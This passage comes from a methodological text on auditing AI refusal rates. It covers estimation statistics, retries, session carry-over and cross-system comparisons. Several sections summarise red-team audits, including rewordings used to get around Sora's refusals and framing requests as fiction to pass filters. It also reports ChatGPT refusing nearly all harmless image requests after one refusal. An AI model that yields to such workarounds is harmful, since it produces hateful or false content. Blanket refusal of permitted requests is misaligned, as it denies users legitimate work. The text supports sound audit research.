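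The error can be large in real data too. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators would make hateful pictures of ethnic and religious groups with animals or toy characters in place of people. They ran the whole test three times, with 4,750 scheduled queries in each run. To build a test set for hate detectors, they then looked for one suitable picture per query, using the second or third run only when the first had none. They found 4,370, so the any-of-3 rate was 92%. Of these pictures, 96.2% came from the first run, so the first-attempt rate was about 88.5%. From that rate, the shortcut would have predicted an any-of-3 rate of 99.8%.

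That prediction did not hold in the later runs. About 546 queries still had no suitable picture after the first run. The second run supplied one for about 22% of them, and the third for about 11% of the rest. If every query had the same 88.5% chance, the second run would have supplied a suitable picture for nearly nine in ten. The easy queries had already succeeded, leaving mostly those that rarely or never work. Not all of these failures were refusals, because a picture also had to be hateful and show a non-human character to qualify.

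### Estimating any-of-k from extra runs

The simplest way to measure any-of-5 is to send each prompt five times and check whether any attempt worked. This gives the right answer on average, but each prompt contributes only a yes or a no. An auditor with more than five runs per prompt can estimate the rate more precisely.

The usual method comes from tests of programming ability, where researchers call the any-of-k rate pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit earlier work from 2019 with the measure and add a less noisy way to estimate it. If c of a prompt's n runs were acceptances, the estimate is

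any-of-k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For example, if one run in ten was an acceptance, there are 252 ways to choose five runs and 126 of them leave out the acceptance, so the any-of-5 estimate is 50%. The auditor calculates this for each prompt and averages the results. The same reasoning gives C(c, k)/C(n, k) for all-of-k.

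For a prompt with a 10% chance of acceptance on each run, increasing the number of runs from five to twenty reduces the standard error of the any-of-5 estimate from 49 percentage points to 23.

An auditor might instead put the prompt's observed rate, c/n, into 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues show that this gives too low a figure on average. For a prompt with a 10% chance per run, the estimate from ten runs averages 35%, while the true any-of-5 chance is 41%. They found that some of the gap remains even with more than five times as many runs as attempts. However, the same formula tends to overstate any-of-k when applied to the average rate of a varied set of prompts.

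Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per problem to estimate rates for up to 100 attempts. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100, although the shortcut would have predicted practically 100%. The best temperature depended on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because more varied answers make it more likely that at least one is right. A refusal audit could show a similar pattern, so an auditor who knows the temperature should report it with an any-of-k rate.

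The estimator works only for k up to n, and extrapolating to larger k is risky. Suppose the six prompts that never work in the example had a 1% chance of working per attempt. The any-of-5 rate would rise only from 28% to 31%, which a small audit could easily miss, but the any-of-100 rate would rise from 40% to 78%.

How much a very persistent user can get depends on prompts whose chance of acceptance is close to zero, which are the hardest to measure. For any one prompt that sometimes works, the chance that no attempt has been accepted shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why success over a whole set can rise much more slowly. If enough problems have a chance of success near zero, the share still unsolved shrinks only as a power of k, the number of attempts. With a power of one half, doubling the number of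 attempts would remove only about 29% of the remaining failures.

### Stopping at the first acceptance

Auditors can save trials by moving on to the next prompt as soon as one attempt works. This makes the acceptance rate per attempt easy to miscalculate. Suppose every prompt has a 20% chance of acceptance and the auditor allows at most five attempts. One possible method is to divide each prompt's acceptances by its attempts and average the results. A prompt accepted on the first attempt scores 100%, one accepted on the second scores 50%, and one that never succeeds scores zero. The expected average is

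0.2 × (1 + 0.8/2 + 0.8²/3 + 0.8³/4 + 0.8⁴/5) = 0.36

The result is 36% instead of 20% because a prompt that succeeds early gets no further trials, in which it would probably have failed.

Pooling all the attempts avoids this problem when the prompts are alike. A hundred such prompts would produce about 67 acceptances in 336 attempts, or 20%. But when prompts differ, the hard ones receive more attempts and pull the pooled rate down. In the ten-prompt example, the auditor would expect 2.8 acceptances in 41 attempts, or 7%, although the true average is 17%. The six prompts that never work account for 30 of those attempts, and the one that always works for only one. Averaging prompt by prompt would give 21%, which is too high.

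If the auditor stops early, the first attempts still give an unbiased estimate of the 17% average, and the final outcomes still give the any-of-5 rate of 28%. But the auditor can't calculate the all-of-5 rate without knowing whether a prompt that worked once would have kept working. In this example, stopping early saves only nine of 50 trials.

The reverse rule causes the opposite bias. If an auditor sent each of the ten prompts a second time only when the first attempt had worked, and pooled all the attempts, the acceptance rate would be about 25%, because the prompts most likely to succeed would get extra trials.

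### Several pictures from one request

Some products return several pictures for one request. The auditor can then report the share of requested pictures that arrived, the share of requests that produced at least one, or the share that produced all of them. These rates can differ widely, depending on whether the pictures in a batch tend to fail together.

Suppose a product makes four pictures per request and 70% of all requested pictures reach the user. An output filter that checks each picture separately might cause all the failures, or the input filter or chat model might cause them all by stopping whole requests before any pictures are made. The table shows these two extremes and a mixture in which the input filter or chat model stops 20% of requests and the output filter blocks one in eight of the remaining pictures.

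| Cause of the failures | Pictures delivered | Requests with at least one picture | Requests with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each picture | 70% | 99% | 24% |
| Mixture of both | 70% | 80% | 47% |
| Shared step only | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If images from the same request tend to fail together, four of them provide less evidence than four from separate requests, so the design effect applies to batches as well as to repeated prompts.

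Filtered pictures should stay in the denominator, so a request for four pictures that returns three has a success rate per picture of 75%, not 100%. A rule about which picture to keep can also hide filtered pictures. For *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, a 2024 test of how image generators depict politicians, Kayser-Bril kept only the first picture that Midjourney returned for each prompt. This sensibly gives each prompt equal weight. But if a product silently removes blocked pictures from a batch, the first picture returned is the first to survive the filter. The auditor would then measure the share of requests that return at least one picture, not the success rate per picture.

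An auditor who requests each picture separately also learns little about individual prompts from a rate per picture. Dai and colleagues asked Nano Banana 2 for three pictures for each of 1,831 prompts and received 4,328 of the 5,493. These could have come from as few as 79% of the prompts or from nearly all of them. The model returned nothing for 44% of requests about race and 19% of those about professions, and it failed all three times on some harmless prompts, including one about a bartender taking an order. Dai and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each category and not filling in the missing pictures with estimates.

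The range is even wider for DALL-E 3 in *CuRe*, which reports that the model generated 97.6% of the requested pictures of food but 33.5% of those of people. These percentages are consistent with a design of four pictures for each of 200 prompts per category. If so, between a third and all of the prompts about people could have produced at least one picture. Publishing the number of pictures received for each prompt would show how many did.

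### Repeats, retries and rewordings

An exact repeat in a clean session measures the same probability again, which a second attempt in the same conversation may not.

Resending a prompt after an error is fair if the error was unrelated to the content. Suppose a chatbot delivers the picture in 50% of trials, explicitly refuses in 20% and returns a generic error in 30%. If the auditor retries errors up to twice, about 70% of prompts will end in a picture. That is close to the correct rate if the errors are technical failures, since the chatbot accepts 71% of the requests it processes. If the errors are silent moderation, the correct rate is 50%, and the retries have inflated it by about 20 points.

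*VideoGen-Agent* (2026), a study of AI agents that make videos, allowed at most two retries of the same request after a technical failure and treated any change to the prompt as a separate decision by the agent. The researchers planned to flag cases that still had no video instead of dropping them, but none remained in the final runs. If only the judge failed, they ran it again on the same video. An auditor should do the same, because generating a new picture after a judging error replaces the one that needed a label.

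A reworded prompt may have a very different acceptance probability. Chu and colleagues wrote their text prompts in English and Chinese, and GPT Image 2 returned a picture for 55.8% of the English ones and 77.3% of the Chinese ones. The rate also varied with the character in the prompt, from 54.3% for a pig to between 67.1% and 73.8% for each of the others. An any-of-k rate that combines such prompts measures how often a user can get a picture by varying the request, and it depends on which variations the auditor tries.

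The distinction can also matter for harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* reports getting past some refusals only by adding that the content was fictional. Someone who didn't think to add that would still have been refused, however many times they tried.

Planned rewordings are less of a problem. Hoag and colleagues prepared nine prompts for each of 201 celebrities, fictional characters and logos, some naming the subject and others only describing it. They tested all nine instead of saving the alternatives for subjects a model had refused. An auditor can therefore compare the kinds of wording without the bias that comes from rewording only the failures.

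### Attempt rules in published audits

News and campaign organizations often test each prompt until they have a clear answer, and they do not always report how many attempts that took. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, did report this for its October 2025 test of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). It asked for videos of 20 false news claims, and Sora produced 11 on the first attempt. When Sora refused a prompt, NewsGuard tried up to two rewordings meant to get around the refusal, which brought the total to 16.

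The headline rate of 80% is therefore correct as an any-of-3 rate with rewording, but only the first-attempt rate of 55% describes what a person would get by asking once. If the four claims that never succeeded used all three attempts, the pooled rate was between 42% and 48%.

The test can't show how much the rewording helped. Five of the nine claims that Sora first refused succeeded later. But if each had a one-in-three chance of succeeding on any attempt, repeating the original prompts twice would also have produced five successes on average. Resending the original prompts for those nine claims would have provided a comparison. In another part of the test, a prompt that indirectly described a public figure worked on 10 October but failed on 15 and 16 October from several accounts. OpenAI may have changed its filters in between, or the first success may have been luck.

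In a later NewsGuard test, Google's Nano Banana Pro made pictures for all 30 false claims on the first attempt (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025, *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*). Its first-attempt and any-of-3 rates are therefore both 100%, which is 45 points above Sora's first-attempt rate and 20 points above Sora's any-of-3 rate. Neither gap isolates the difference between the two products, because the tests used different claims and NewsGuard left those centered on named public officials out of the Sora test.

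The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four video generators with 50 hateful prompts between August and October 2025. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports that Sora 2 refused 30 of the prompts, Google's Veo 3 refused ten, Hedra's model refused two and the original Sora refused none. The report does not give the number of attempts per prompt, so a refusal could mean that the product refused once or every time.

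| Audit | Attempts per prompt | Main result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Three, whatever the result | 88.3% of scheduled queries produced a hateful picture | Average over attempts |
| Rubinson and Chomnalez | One, then up to two rewordings after a refusal | 80% of claims | Any-of-3 with rewording |
| Chomnalez and Rubinson | One | 100% of claims | First attempt |
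| ADL | Not stated | Sora 2 accepted 40% of prompts | Unclear |

Chu and colleagues' design is the most informative of the four because they completed all three runs regardless of earlier results. They also report separate rates per scheduled query and per generated picture, and a product's rank can depend on which rate is used. When they asked for pictures from text alone, every picture GPT Image 2 made was hateful, which tied it with the worst of the eight generators. But it made pictures for only 66.6% of the queries, so it had the lowest rate of hateful pictures per query.

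In their conversational test, each attempt consisted of two requests. If the first failed, the researchers skipped the second but still counted it as a failure, so a single refusal at the start counted as two. GPT Image 2 generated pictures for 81.8% of all scheduled requests, including the skipped ones, but the rate could have been as high as 90% among the requests it actually received.

ADL doesn't say how many times it tried each prompt, which matters most when comparing its 40% figure for Sora 2 with NewsGuard's 80%. That gap is too large to blame on chance. But if ADL tried each prompt only once, the fairer comparison is with NewsGuard's first-attempt rate of 55%. With 50 prompts in ADL's test and 20 in NewsGuard's, chance alone could easily produce that smaller gap.

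## Keeping test sessions separate

Carry-over is any effect of an earlier trial on the result of a later one. It makes repeated trials less informative and can also push the measured refusal rate up or down, a bias that more trials won't correct.

Earlier prompts affect later ones most directly within the same conversation, since the model and the filters may use every earlier message and picture in it. A chatbot may also apply stored facts about the user to new conversations, as well as custom instructions, which are standing preferences the user has written. The company may treat an account more strictly after repeated violations. Cookies, which let a website recognize a browser, and the user's location can also affect the result.

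Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that even answering one harmless question first lowered nine commercial models' compliance with the next request by about 18 percentage points on average.

### DeVilling's watermark experiment

*The Violation State*, by Bentley DeVilling of Course Correct Labs, provides the clearest evidence of carry-over in an image product. On 14 November 2025, DeVilling ran 40 sessions by hand, each starting in a new chat, in ChatGPT's web interface, which identified its model as GPT-5.1.

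In 30 of the sessions, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photo from a real estate listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the white text. ChatGPT refused. It also refused when DeVilling then asked for a new picture of the room that did not copy the copyrighted one, an alternative ChatGPT sometimes offered. DeVilling then made five harmless requests, always in the same order: pictures of a kitchen, a bedroom, a blue and gold pattern and a coffee cup, and then a Python function to calculate mortgage payments. The ten control sessions contained only those five requests.

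After the watermark request, ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 harmless image requests (97%). It refused none of the 40 in the control sessions. It wrote the Python function in all 40 sessions, so the effect did not extend to that text request. The request for an image of a coffee cup, unrelated to real estate, failed in all 30 sessions that began with the watermark request.

DeVilling's significance test treats all 160 image requests as independent, so counting sessions is safer. All 30 sessions that began with the watermark request contained at least one refusal, and none of the ten controls did. If the opening had made no difference, the chance that the ten sessions without a refusal would be exactly the ten controls is about one in 850 million. Every image request failed in 26 of the 30 watermark sessions and in none of the controls, a difference that is also very unlikely to occur by chance.

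Counting sessions raises the 95% upper limit on the controls' refusal rate from 9% to 31%, which is still far below 88%, the lower limit on the share of watermark sessions with a refusal.

### Cause and duration

Besides lacking a refusal, the control sessions had no uploaded picture, and their test prompts came at the start of the conversation instead of after two other exchanges. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that even a blank picture can change how often a model refuses. They attached a plain white image to text requests and tested open models in 22 settings. The image made the model clearly stricter in ten settings and clearly more lenient in seven. One small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, refused 40.0% of harmless but risky-sounding requests without the image and 74.1% with it. For another, MiMo-VL-7B, the rate fell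 from 43.6% to 20.2%. In most settings, ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image.

That 34-point rise was the largest on harmless requests, and DeVilling's prompts did not even sound risky. An uploaded picture is therefore unlikely to explain all of a jump from 0% to 97%, but it may explain part. To find out, a researcher could vary the upload and the refusal separately. One group of sessions would have neither, and a second would have the photo and an edit that ChatGPT accepts, such as brightening the room. A third would have a refused text request and no photo, and a fourth would have both the photo and a refusal. With an effect this large, ten sessions per group would probably be enough.

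Each of those sessions should contain only one test prompt. By the time DeVilling asked for the coffee cup, ChatGPT had usually refused five requests in the same conversation, and each new refusal could have renewed the effect, so the experiment can't show how long the effect of a single refusal lasts. ChatGPT also refused the coffee cup every time, but that might be because the coffee cup always came last.

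DeVilling reports refusal rates of 97.5% within two minutes of the watermark request, 98.1% from two to five minutes and 96.4% after that, and concludes that the effect did not fade within about ten minutes. These figures are unreliable because they add up to 117 refusals instead of 116. They also cover all 120 requests, although DeVilling did not systematically record times in the first 20 sessions, which included 80 of those requests. In the discussion, DeVilling at one point mentions three successful pictures instead of four, so the time figures may come from an earlier count.

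DeVilling suggests that the cause is either a flag that blocks image generation for the rest of the conversation, or a filter that reads the whole conversation and wrongly treats new requests as part of the old one. The four successes are more consistent with the filter, if it nearly always refuses, though four cases can't settle the matter. A flag should have blocked those pictures too. If a success had somehow cleared the flag, the next image request should have worked, but in all four sessions it failed. In 13 of the 30 sessions, ChatGPT's replies gave the earlier requests as the reason for refusing. That is weak evidence, because the chat model may not have information about why a filter blocked a picture and could be producing an explanation from the transcript.

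One person ran the sessions and labeled the results, which is a small weakness here because ChatGPT either delivered a picture or cited its content policy. DeVilling also does not say whether the control sessions came before, after or among the others, which is a bigger concern. If the control sessions ran in a separate block, a temporary fault could have affected only one group. Carry-over is still by far the most likely explanation, at least for ChatGPT in November 2025, because the effect was large and limited to images. OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.1 as the default model by May 2026, so ChatGPT may behave differently now.

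### What a new chat leaves in place

A new chat starts without the earlier messages, but the product may have kept information from them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude can also use information from earlier chats. Memory is on by default in Claude's individual plans, and Claude adds to it during a conversation, so one trial could affect the next even if the auditor opens a new chat.

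Facts about the user can change what a model refuses. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reports that refusal rates for GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, varied with the user's stated age and ethnicity. The model was also more likely to treat users as conservatives if they supported a football team with conservative fans. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) identifies 706 prompts that a model completed for users with some stated identities and not for others. Random variation would give some prompts mixed results, but the difference in refusal rates between users who said they were Black and users who said they were White was much too large for chance. Both studies deliberately gave the model information about the user. A stored memory might have less influence, since the product must first select it as relevant. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories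 affected how models handled risky requests mainly when the memory and the request shared a subject. An auditor who tests variations of the hijab edit for a week with memory switched on creates that overlap.

All three companies offer a temporary kind of chat, but the clean-up differs.

| Type of chat | Uses memory | Uses custom instructions or preferences | Adds to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, regular | If switched on | Yes | If switched on |
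| ChatGPT, temporary and personalized | If switched on | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT, temporary and unpersonalized | No | No | No |
| Gemini, regular | If switched on | If switched on | If switched on |
| Gemini, temporary | No | No | No |
| Claude, regular | If switched on | Yes | If switched on |
| Claude, incognito | No | Yes | No |

OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that users must choose between the personalized and unpersonalized options before they send the first message. Notebookcheck, a technology site, found the new menu on a free account in Germany on 29 August 2026. An older help page, OpenAI's *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app*, promised a "blank slate" but added that ChatGPT would still follow any custom instructions. To understand the conditions of an audit that used temporary chats, readers therefore need to know the date and which option was used.

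An auditor who uses Claude's incognito chats has to clear the preferences by hand, because Claude can still read them in that mode, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. Gemini's temporary chats are not personalized, but the user must sign in with a personal account to use them. An image audit can't be run signed out, because signed-out users can't generate images or upload files, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. In regular chats, Gemini usually shows a label under the reply when it has used saved information, but the label is sometimes wrong, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Gemini can also draw on connected services such as Google Photos and YouTube, which the auditor can disconnect.

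These modes can remove tools as well as memories. Unpersonalized chats in ChatGPT have no plugins, and some Claude users can't create files or run code in incognito chats. If a task needs one of those tools, the auditor could record a failure caused by the missing tool as a refusal.

A private browser window hides the browser's existing cookies from the website, but signing in to the same account makes the account's memory available again.

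### Records attached to the account

No user setting removes all carry-over between sessions. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* states that the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly violate its policies, and lift them after a period with few or no violations. An auditor who tests forbidden requests could trigger those filters and then measure a stricter product than most users see. Anthropic could also ban the account partway through the audit, which would prevent its remaining trials. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that total covers every kind of violation, so it is a poor measure of the risk to an auditor.

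OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in later ones when it detects a serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for self-harm and harm to others. Turning off memory does not turn off this kind of safety context, even in an unpersonalized chat.

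The hijab edit should be unaffected. But CNN and CCDH sent 18 scenarios about planned violence from only two fictional accounts. If they repeated that test on ChatGPT today, notes from the first scenarios could make the chatbot more cautious in later ones. The measured refusal rate might be accurate for a user who asks about one attack after another, but too high for someone who asks once. Using a fresh account for each scenario would avoid this, but would require 18 accounts.

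DeVilling saw no warnings and no sign that ChatGPT became stricter over the 30 watermark sessions, and concluded that the effect stayed within each conversation. But ChatGPT was already refusing 97% of the image requests in those sessions, so the rate had almost no room to rise. Only the control sessions could have shown whether ChatGPT had become stricter with the account, and only if they were run after many of the watermark sessions.

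### Lessons from search engines

Researchers auditing search engines faced the same problem more than a decade ago. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and immediately afterwards for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. The results of the second search included pages about the chain in Hawaii.

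To see how long one search affected the next, the researchers used one browser to search for a term, wait, and search for a second term, while another browser searched only for the second. With waits of less than ten minutes, the two browsers shared about seven results out of ten. After ten minutes the effect disappeared, so the researchers left 11 minutes between searches in the rest of the study. The effect occurred with and without a Google account, but not on Bing or DuckDuckGo.

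*Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found the effect again. After a search for train tickets to Manchester, a search for pizza places returned a Manchester result that had not been there before. The result appeared in both the normal and the private browser window, and was gone after another ten minutes. This quick check used only a few searches, but it shows that a private window does not guarantee a clean session.

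Waiting is less useful with chatbots because messages stay in a conversation however long the auditor waits, and a saved memory can last until someone deletes it. A pause might help with account-level filters, but Anthropic does not state how long those last. Leaving 11 minutes between trials would also make 200 trials on one account take about 37 hours.

Paired control accounts are easier to adopt. In each experiment, Hannák and colleagues duplicated one account and ran the same searches on both copies at the same time, from the same part of the network. Any difference between the copies had to be noise, so the researchers counted only differences beyond that level as personalization. They also recruited 200 Google users and compared each user's results with those of two fresh accounts. The users' results differed from a fresh account's more often than the fresh accounts' results differed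 from each other, by 11.7 percentage points.

A refusal audit can use the same comparison to measure the effect of memory. Suppose an auditor sends 200 prompts once each from two identical accounts with memory off and a third with memory on. The two memory-off accounts differ on 20 prompts, and the memory-on account differs from each of them on 50. With only one memory-off account, the auditor would attribute all 50 differences to memory, when random variation alone produces about 20. Counting differences prompt by prompt also reveals changes that the overall refusal rate would miss, such as 15 new refusals offset by 15 new acceptances.

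Hannák and colleagues found that changing location and signing in affected search results, but the browser and the age and gender on the account did not. When they rented 22 machines from an Amazon data center in Virginia, Google treated nine of them as if they were in the United Kingdom. Location may affect chatbots in other ways, since Gemini uses it to tailor replies and ChatGPT's memory features vary by region. An auditor who uses rented servers should check the location that the product has assumed, which Gemini's web app displays in its menu.

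### A working procedure

An auditor who wants to test 40 image edits five times each could open five new accounts and send every edit once from each. If one account behaves oddly, it then affects all the edits equally instead of making a few look unusual. The accounts should have the same plan, stated age, language and country, and the auditor should use them for nothing else. Five accounts may still miss a difference that affects few users. If a company gives a new version to 10% of accounts, there is a 59% chance that all five will be on the old version.

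The auditor switches off memory, empties the custom instructions and disconnects other apps. To check for mistakes, the auditor mentions an invented fact in one chat, such as a cat's name, and asks for it in a new one. If the chatbot gives the name, the sessions are not separate. Failure to give it doesn't rule out carry-over, because products use memory selectively and safety notes may never show up in an answer.

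The auditor starts a new temporary chat for each trial and uploads the photo again. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude don't let users reopen a temporary chat, so the auditor has to save the reply and the picture before leaving. The auditor should avoid ChatGPT's save button, because it turns the conversation into a regular chat that can add to the account's memory.

Software can do much of this work. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in five commercial AI agents, researchers signed in to each test account by hand, then used a program to open the chats, send the prompts and record the replies. Gemini's replies appear gradually, so the program read each one until two readings matched, up to a limit of five. A single reading could capture only half a reply or miss a picture that arrived a few seconds later.

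The auditor should send the prompts in a different random order from each account. Suppose the auditor instead sends all the hijab edits first and all the turban edits second, and halfway through, the company tightens its filters, raising the refusal rate for both from 20% to 40%. The audit would report that the chatbot refuses turban edits twice as often as hijab edits. In random order, both rates would come out near 30%, and a plot of refusals over time would show the change.

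Random order also lets the auditor check for carry-over between chats, by comparing refusal rates in trials that followed a request likely to be refused with those in trials that followed a harmless one. With 100 trials of each kind and refusal rates near 30%, this comparison would reliably detect only a gap of about 18 percentage points or more, so it can rule out a large effect but not a small one.

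Control prompts show whether the account still works normally. Running one after every ten trials would give each account four control prompts. If the account had entered a state like the one in DeVilling's conversations, the first control prompt would almost certainly fail. But a weaker problem could easily go undetected. If it blocked 20% of control prompts, all four would still succeed 41% of the time.

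Very easy control prompts are also poor at detecting a stricter filter. If a company lowers a filter's threshold for one account, the share of pictures blocked might rise from 16% to 50% for a borderline prompt, but only from about 0.1% to 2% for an easy one. It therefore helps to add a harmless prompt that the product sometimes refused in a pilot, and to repeat it throughout the audit.

The auditor should decide in advance what to do when a control fails. A sensible rule is to pause the account, mark every trial since the last successful control as suspect, and report the results with and without those trials. An auditor who decides afterwards may be tempted to drop only the trials with inconvenient results.

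For every trial, the log should record the exact prompt, the uploaded file, the full reply and the label, along with the time, account, plan, location, type of chat, memory setting, model name and position in the sequence. The model name can change during a session. Gemini subscribers who reach their usage limit can continue with Flash-Lite, a smaller model, and an auditor who didn't notice would treat results from two models as results from one.

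### Users who don't start clean

Most people don't use chatbots in clean sessions. They leave memory on, return to old conversations and ask for one picture after another, so a refusal rate from clean sessions may not reflect what most of them experience. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) asked ChatGPT users to share their saved memories and custom instructions and then paste a set prompt into their own accounts. According to a summary in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the same prompt could get a different response in a real user's session than in a call to a model with no history.

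The objection is right about what clean sessions measure, but testing in whatever context an account happens to have is no better. In DeVilling's experiment, ChatGPT refused 97% of harmless image requests that came after a refusal and 0% of those that didn't. If 5% of all harmless image requests came after a similar refusal, and ChatGPT accepted all the others, it would refuse about 5% overall. If 20% did, it would refuse about 19%. Outsiders don't know the real share, so a single blended rate would mostly reflect the auditor's guess about it. Two separate rates are more useful because anyone can combine them with their own estimate of that share.

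An auditor can also vary the context in which the chatbot is tested. One group of trials runs in clean sessions, another in accounts with a written profile and memory on, and a third after an earlier request that the chatbot accepted or refused. The auditor uses the same prompts in every group and calculates a separate refusal rate for each. *FORGETMENOT* uses a similar design, with artificial accounts and three memory settings.

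Invented profiles are only guesses about real users. Volunteers' own accounts are more realistic, but each volunteer's history is different and few people will send the same prompt twenty times, so a refusal might come from the history or from chance. Hannák and colleagues' design for search engines would also help here. Each time a volunteer sends a prompt, the auditor sends the same one from two clean accounts. How often the two clean accounts get different results shows how much a volunteer's results would differ from a clean account's by chance alone.

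## Comparing systems, interfaces and dates

Two refusal rates can differ because of the chatbots or because of anything else that differed between the tests, such as the wording of the prompts, the interface, the location or the week. Sending every system the same prompts rules out differences in wording, but the other differences need separate precautions.

### Three image services around an election

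Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, tested three image services for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024. They started with 200 news headlines, 25 for each of eight politicians, including Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and their running mates. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned each headline into a request for a photograph and then paraphrased the request, which made 400 prompts. The researchers sent every prompt once a week, through the companies' APIs, to OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core and StarryAI, a less well-known art service. The results describe the services as they were in 2024.

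OpenAI blocked 17.0% of its 7,200 requests, Stability AI blocked 14.8% and StarryAI blocked none. Stability AI's average does not describe any of the 18 weeks. The company blocked almost nothing until late October, two weeks before the vote, when its weekly rate jumped to about 64%. The rate stayed high until two weeks after the vote, and the researchers saw no clear change in the company's stated policy. An auditor would have found Stability AI almost unrestricted in mid-October and much the strictest of the three a week later.

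Chance can't explain a jump from about three blocked prompts to about 255. A fault in the researchers' software is also unlikely, because they sent the same prompts to all three services and only Stability AI's rate jumped. The company blocked 96% of the prompts about the four candidates on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about the other four politicians, so it may have added a filter for the candidates' names. Such a filter would also have blocked some of the prompts about other politicians, such as one about Senator Mark Kelly that put Harris in the picture with him.

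OpenAI's weekly rate mostly stayed between 15% and 20%. A weekly rate based on these 400 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.9 percentage points from chance alone, so movements of this size are not evidence of a change in policy.

The results for individual prompts are harder to interpret. Only three prompts failed every week, one at OpenAI and two at Stability AI. The one at OpenAI asked for a photograph of Harris staging a coup against Joe Biden. Of the prompts that OpenAI blocked at least once, it blocked about 82% in fewer than half of the weeks. Greene and colleagues conclude that blocking was inconsistent over time, but chance could produce this pattern even if OpenAI never changed its filters. If a prompt has a constant 20% chance of being blocked, 18 weekly trials will include both outcomes 98% of the time. With one trial a week, an auditor can't tell whether a change in a single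 prompt's result came from a new policy or from chance. Sending each prompt several times on the same day would have shown how much the decisions varied while the policy was probably fixed.

### Missing names and changed wording

OpenAI also rewrote every prompt that it did not block. All the original prompts named a politician, but only 1% of the rewritten ones did, and most of those used "Vance" as a first name. A request for a photograph of Tim Walz campaigning became a request for "a Caucasian male politician". This is a substitution, because the user would receive a picture of somebody else.

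If every unblocked request counts as accepted, OpenAI accepted 83% of requests and Stability AI 85%. If a request counts only when the image generator received the politician's name, OpenAI's rate falls below 1%, while Stability AI's stays at 85% because the researchers saw no sign that it removed names. An automatic comparison of the prompts could easily have missed this difference, because the average score for similarity in meaning between the original and rewritten prompts never fell below 0.92 out of a maximum of 1.

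The paraphrases test how much small changes in wording matter. Stability AI nearly always made the same decision about both versions of a prompt, but OpenAI often did not. Greene and colleagues report that when OpenAI blocked one version, it blocked the other only 25% of the time, but their other figures imply about 40%. OpenAI made different decisions in 20% of pairs, so it blocked only the original in about 10% of pairs and only the paraphrase in about 10%. Since it blocked 17% of all requests, it must have blocked both versions in about 7% of pairs, and 7 out of 17 is about 40%. The 25% appears to be the percentage of pairs with at least one block in which both versions were blocked.

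Even 40% is low, but the new wording may not be the cause. The researchers did not send identical prompts twice in the same week. If an exact repeat of a blocked prompt also had only a 40% chance of being blocked, the paraphrasing would have made no difference. An audit of sensitivity to wording therefore needs repeats of each version, so that the auditor can compare how often results differ between versions with how often they differ between repeats of the same version.

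Agreement between companies also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. OpenAI and Stability AI made the same decision on 74% of requests, but two services with these blocking rates and unrelated filters would agree on about 73%.

### A Gemini update

A product can also change substantially while its overall rate barely changes. Google released a new version of Gemini Flash during Steel and colleagues' audit of harmful text in May and June 2026. They repeated the whole API test on the new version, with the same ten kinds of harmful output in English and French and 60 runs per version. Gemini produced the harmful content in 58% of runs before the update and 62% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain, but the results for individual harms changed much more.

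| Type of harm | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm in children | 10 of 12 runs | 4 of 12 runs |
| Cyberbullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Help with terrorism (English only) | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Help with making intimate images without consent | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The languages moved apart too. The rate rose from 57% to 77% in English and fell from 60% to 47% in French.

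If the runs were independent, chance would produce a change as large as that for self-harm about 4% of the time, and one as large as that for cyberbullying about 2% of the time. But the audit covered six types of harm, which made it more likely that at least one would change this much by chance. The cyberbullying runs also all had the same goal, with three in each language. A language model conducted the conversations and wrote new messages each time, so the two versions of Gemini did not receive identical prompts. Across the audit, repeated runs of the same test ended in different verdicts 27% of the time. The update probably made Gemini safer on some subjects and less safe on others, but the size of each change is very uncertain.

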